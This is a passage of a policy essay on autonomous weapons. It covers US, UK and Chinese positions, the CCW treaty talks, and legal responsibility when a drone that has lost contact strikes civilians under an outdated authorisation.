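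Gallego argues that a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces after a bad incident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. An enemy who can cut an aircraft's link and feed it false data can also choose a moment when civilians or allied troops are nearby. Gallego offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, and he asks whether the Pentagon has studied it.

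Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried about the update. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill would partly do this by prohibiting the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define that phrase, so the directive's vagueness would carry over into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

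The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true of current practice, but it doesn't describe what the directive allows.

### The April targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised its general doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. It hasn't released the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It writes that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

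These are forecasts, and a weapon would still need approval under the directive. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The forecast still matters here because monitoring needs a connection, and if that is lost, AI-initiated strikes may continue with nobody watching. A military that makes this change has to write an explicit rule for what the system does when contact is lost, and the passages Bloomberg quotes don't contain one.

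### Britain and China

In a 2022 policy paper, the British Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that use force without "context-appropriate human involvement". It said this involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set on a system's operation. On that view, a human can be sufficiently involved before the aircraft takes off, so losing contact doesn't automatically make a later strike unacceptable. Whether the strike is acceptable depends on whether the limits fit the context, as in Schmitt and Thurnher's argument.

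China puts more weight on the ability to stop a weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the treaty talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop it once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. It described an acceptable weapon as one that humans can suspend at any time.

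The aircraft over the corridor falls between these categories. During the jamming no one can suspend it, so it doesn't qualify as acceptable. But its commander set limits, it attacks only one kind of vehicle, and it doesn't rewrite its own functions, so it lacks several of the features that would make it unacceptable. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, China's definition would ban almost nothing a military would want to build.

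### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a ban. The conference gave negotiators two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

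According to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty by early 2023. The organisation calls for bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on those that target people, and for rules on the rest. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an agreement.

Among those opponents, Russia has argued that existing law is enough, while the United States has preferred voluntary commitments. The United States proposed a code of conduct in 2021, but it won little support. Schmitt and Thurnher make a fuller case against a ban. They argue that states might give up weapons that would harm fewer civilians than today's, and that a ban would come before anyone understood the technology.

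In 2013 they could add that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but that point is much weaker now. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report on Libya had already described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking without a data connection to their operators, although the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. The argument about civilian lives is harder to dismiss because it depends on comparisons that nobody has made in combat.

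A new treaty might not settle what happens when contact is lost. In 2023 the experts in these talks agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The corridor mission already has limits on target, duration and area, so if the treaty contains only limits of this kind, the aircraft could continue after minute 10. If the treaty requires meaningful human control, negotiators will have to decide whether limits set before launch can count as control, a point on which the ICRC disagrees with Schmitt and Thurnher. A clause on deactivation would help only if it covered weapons that can't receive the command.

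### Who answers for a stale authorisation

Suppose the aircraft kills a family on a tractor at minute 70. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, but none of these statements identifies which person made the mistake.

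In a closely parallel case, a swarm is sent against a tank formation that then scatters. If the swarm unlawfully attacks individual tanks, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether command responsibility extends to the person who approved the original target. Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits badly because a drone can't commit a crime, so investigators would have to look at the commander's own decision.

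The legal judgment then depends mainly on what the commander knew at minute 0. If the commander had a report showing that farmers used the road every afternoon, there was reason to set a shorter period or forbid strikes there. If nothing suggested that anyone would come, the authorisation may have been reasonable despite the terrible result. A criminal court would usually need proof of intent or knowledge, and an honest mistake often doesn't meet that standard, even if it was careless.

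Other people may have had a better chance to prevent the deaths. An intelligence officer might have learned at minute 35 that families were leaving a nearby village and not passed this on. Engineers might have known from tests that the software confused tractors with armoured vehicles, and officials might have approved the software anyway. Each would answer for a different failure, and a prosecutor might be unable to show that any one of them caused the strike.

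A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Protocol I, it answers for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, but only for violations. If the limits were reasonable, the software had passed proper tests and headquarters did everything feasible to cancel, the family could have been killed without anyone breaking the law. Human crews can also kill by mistake while following their procedures, as in the Tornado case.

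People can also strike the wrong target because of outdated information. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. NDTV reported that a strike on a school in the city of Minab, apparently the same attack, killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. In such a case, investigators can ask who last checked the record and who relied on it.

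Investigators could ask the same questions about the corridor if the military kept a record of the authorisation, the evidence behind it and the time of the last contact. The directive already calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit. An expiry time would make the inquiry more concrete, because someone had to decide that the permission would last 120 minutes instead of 20, and investigators could ask that person what they knew about the road.
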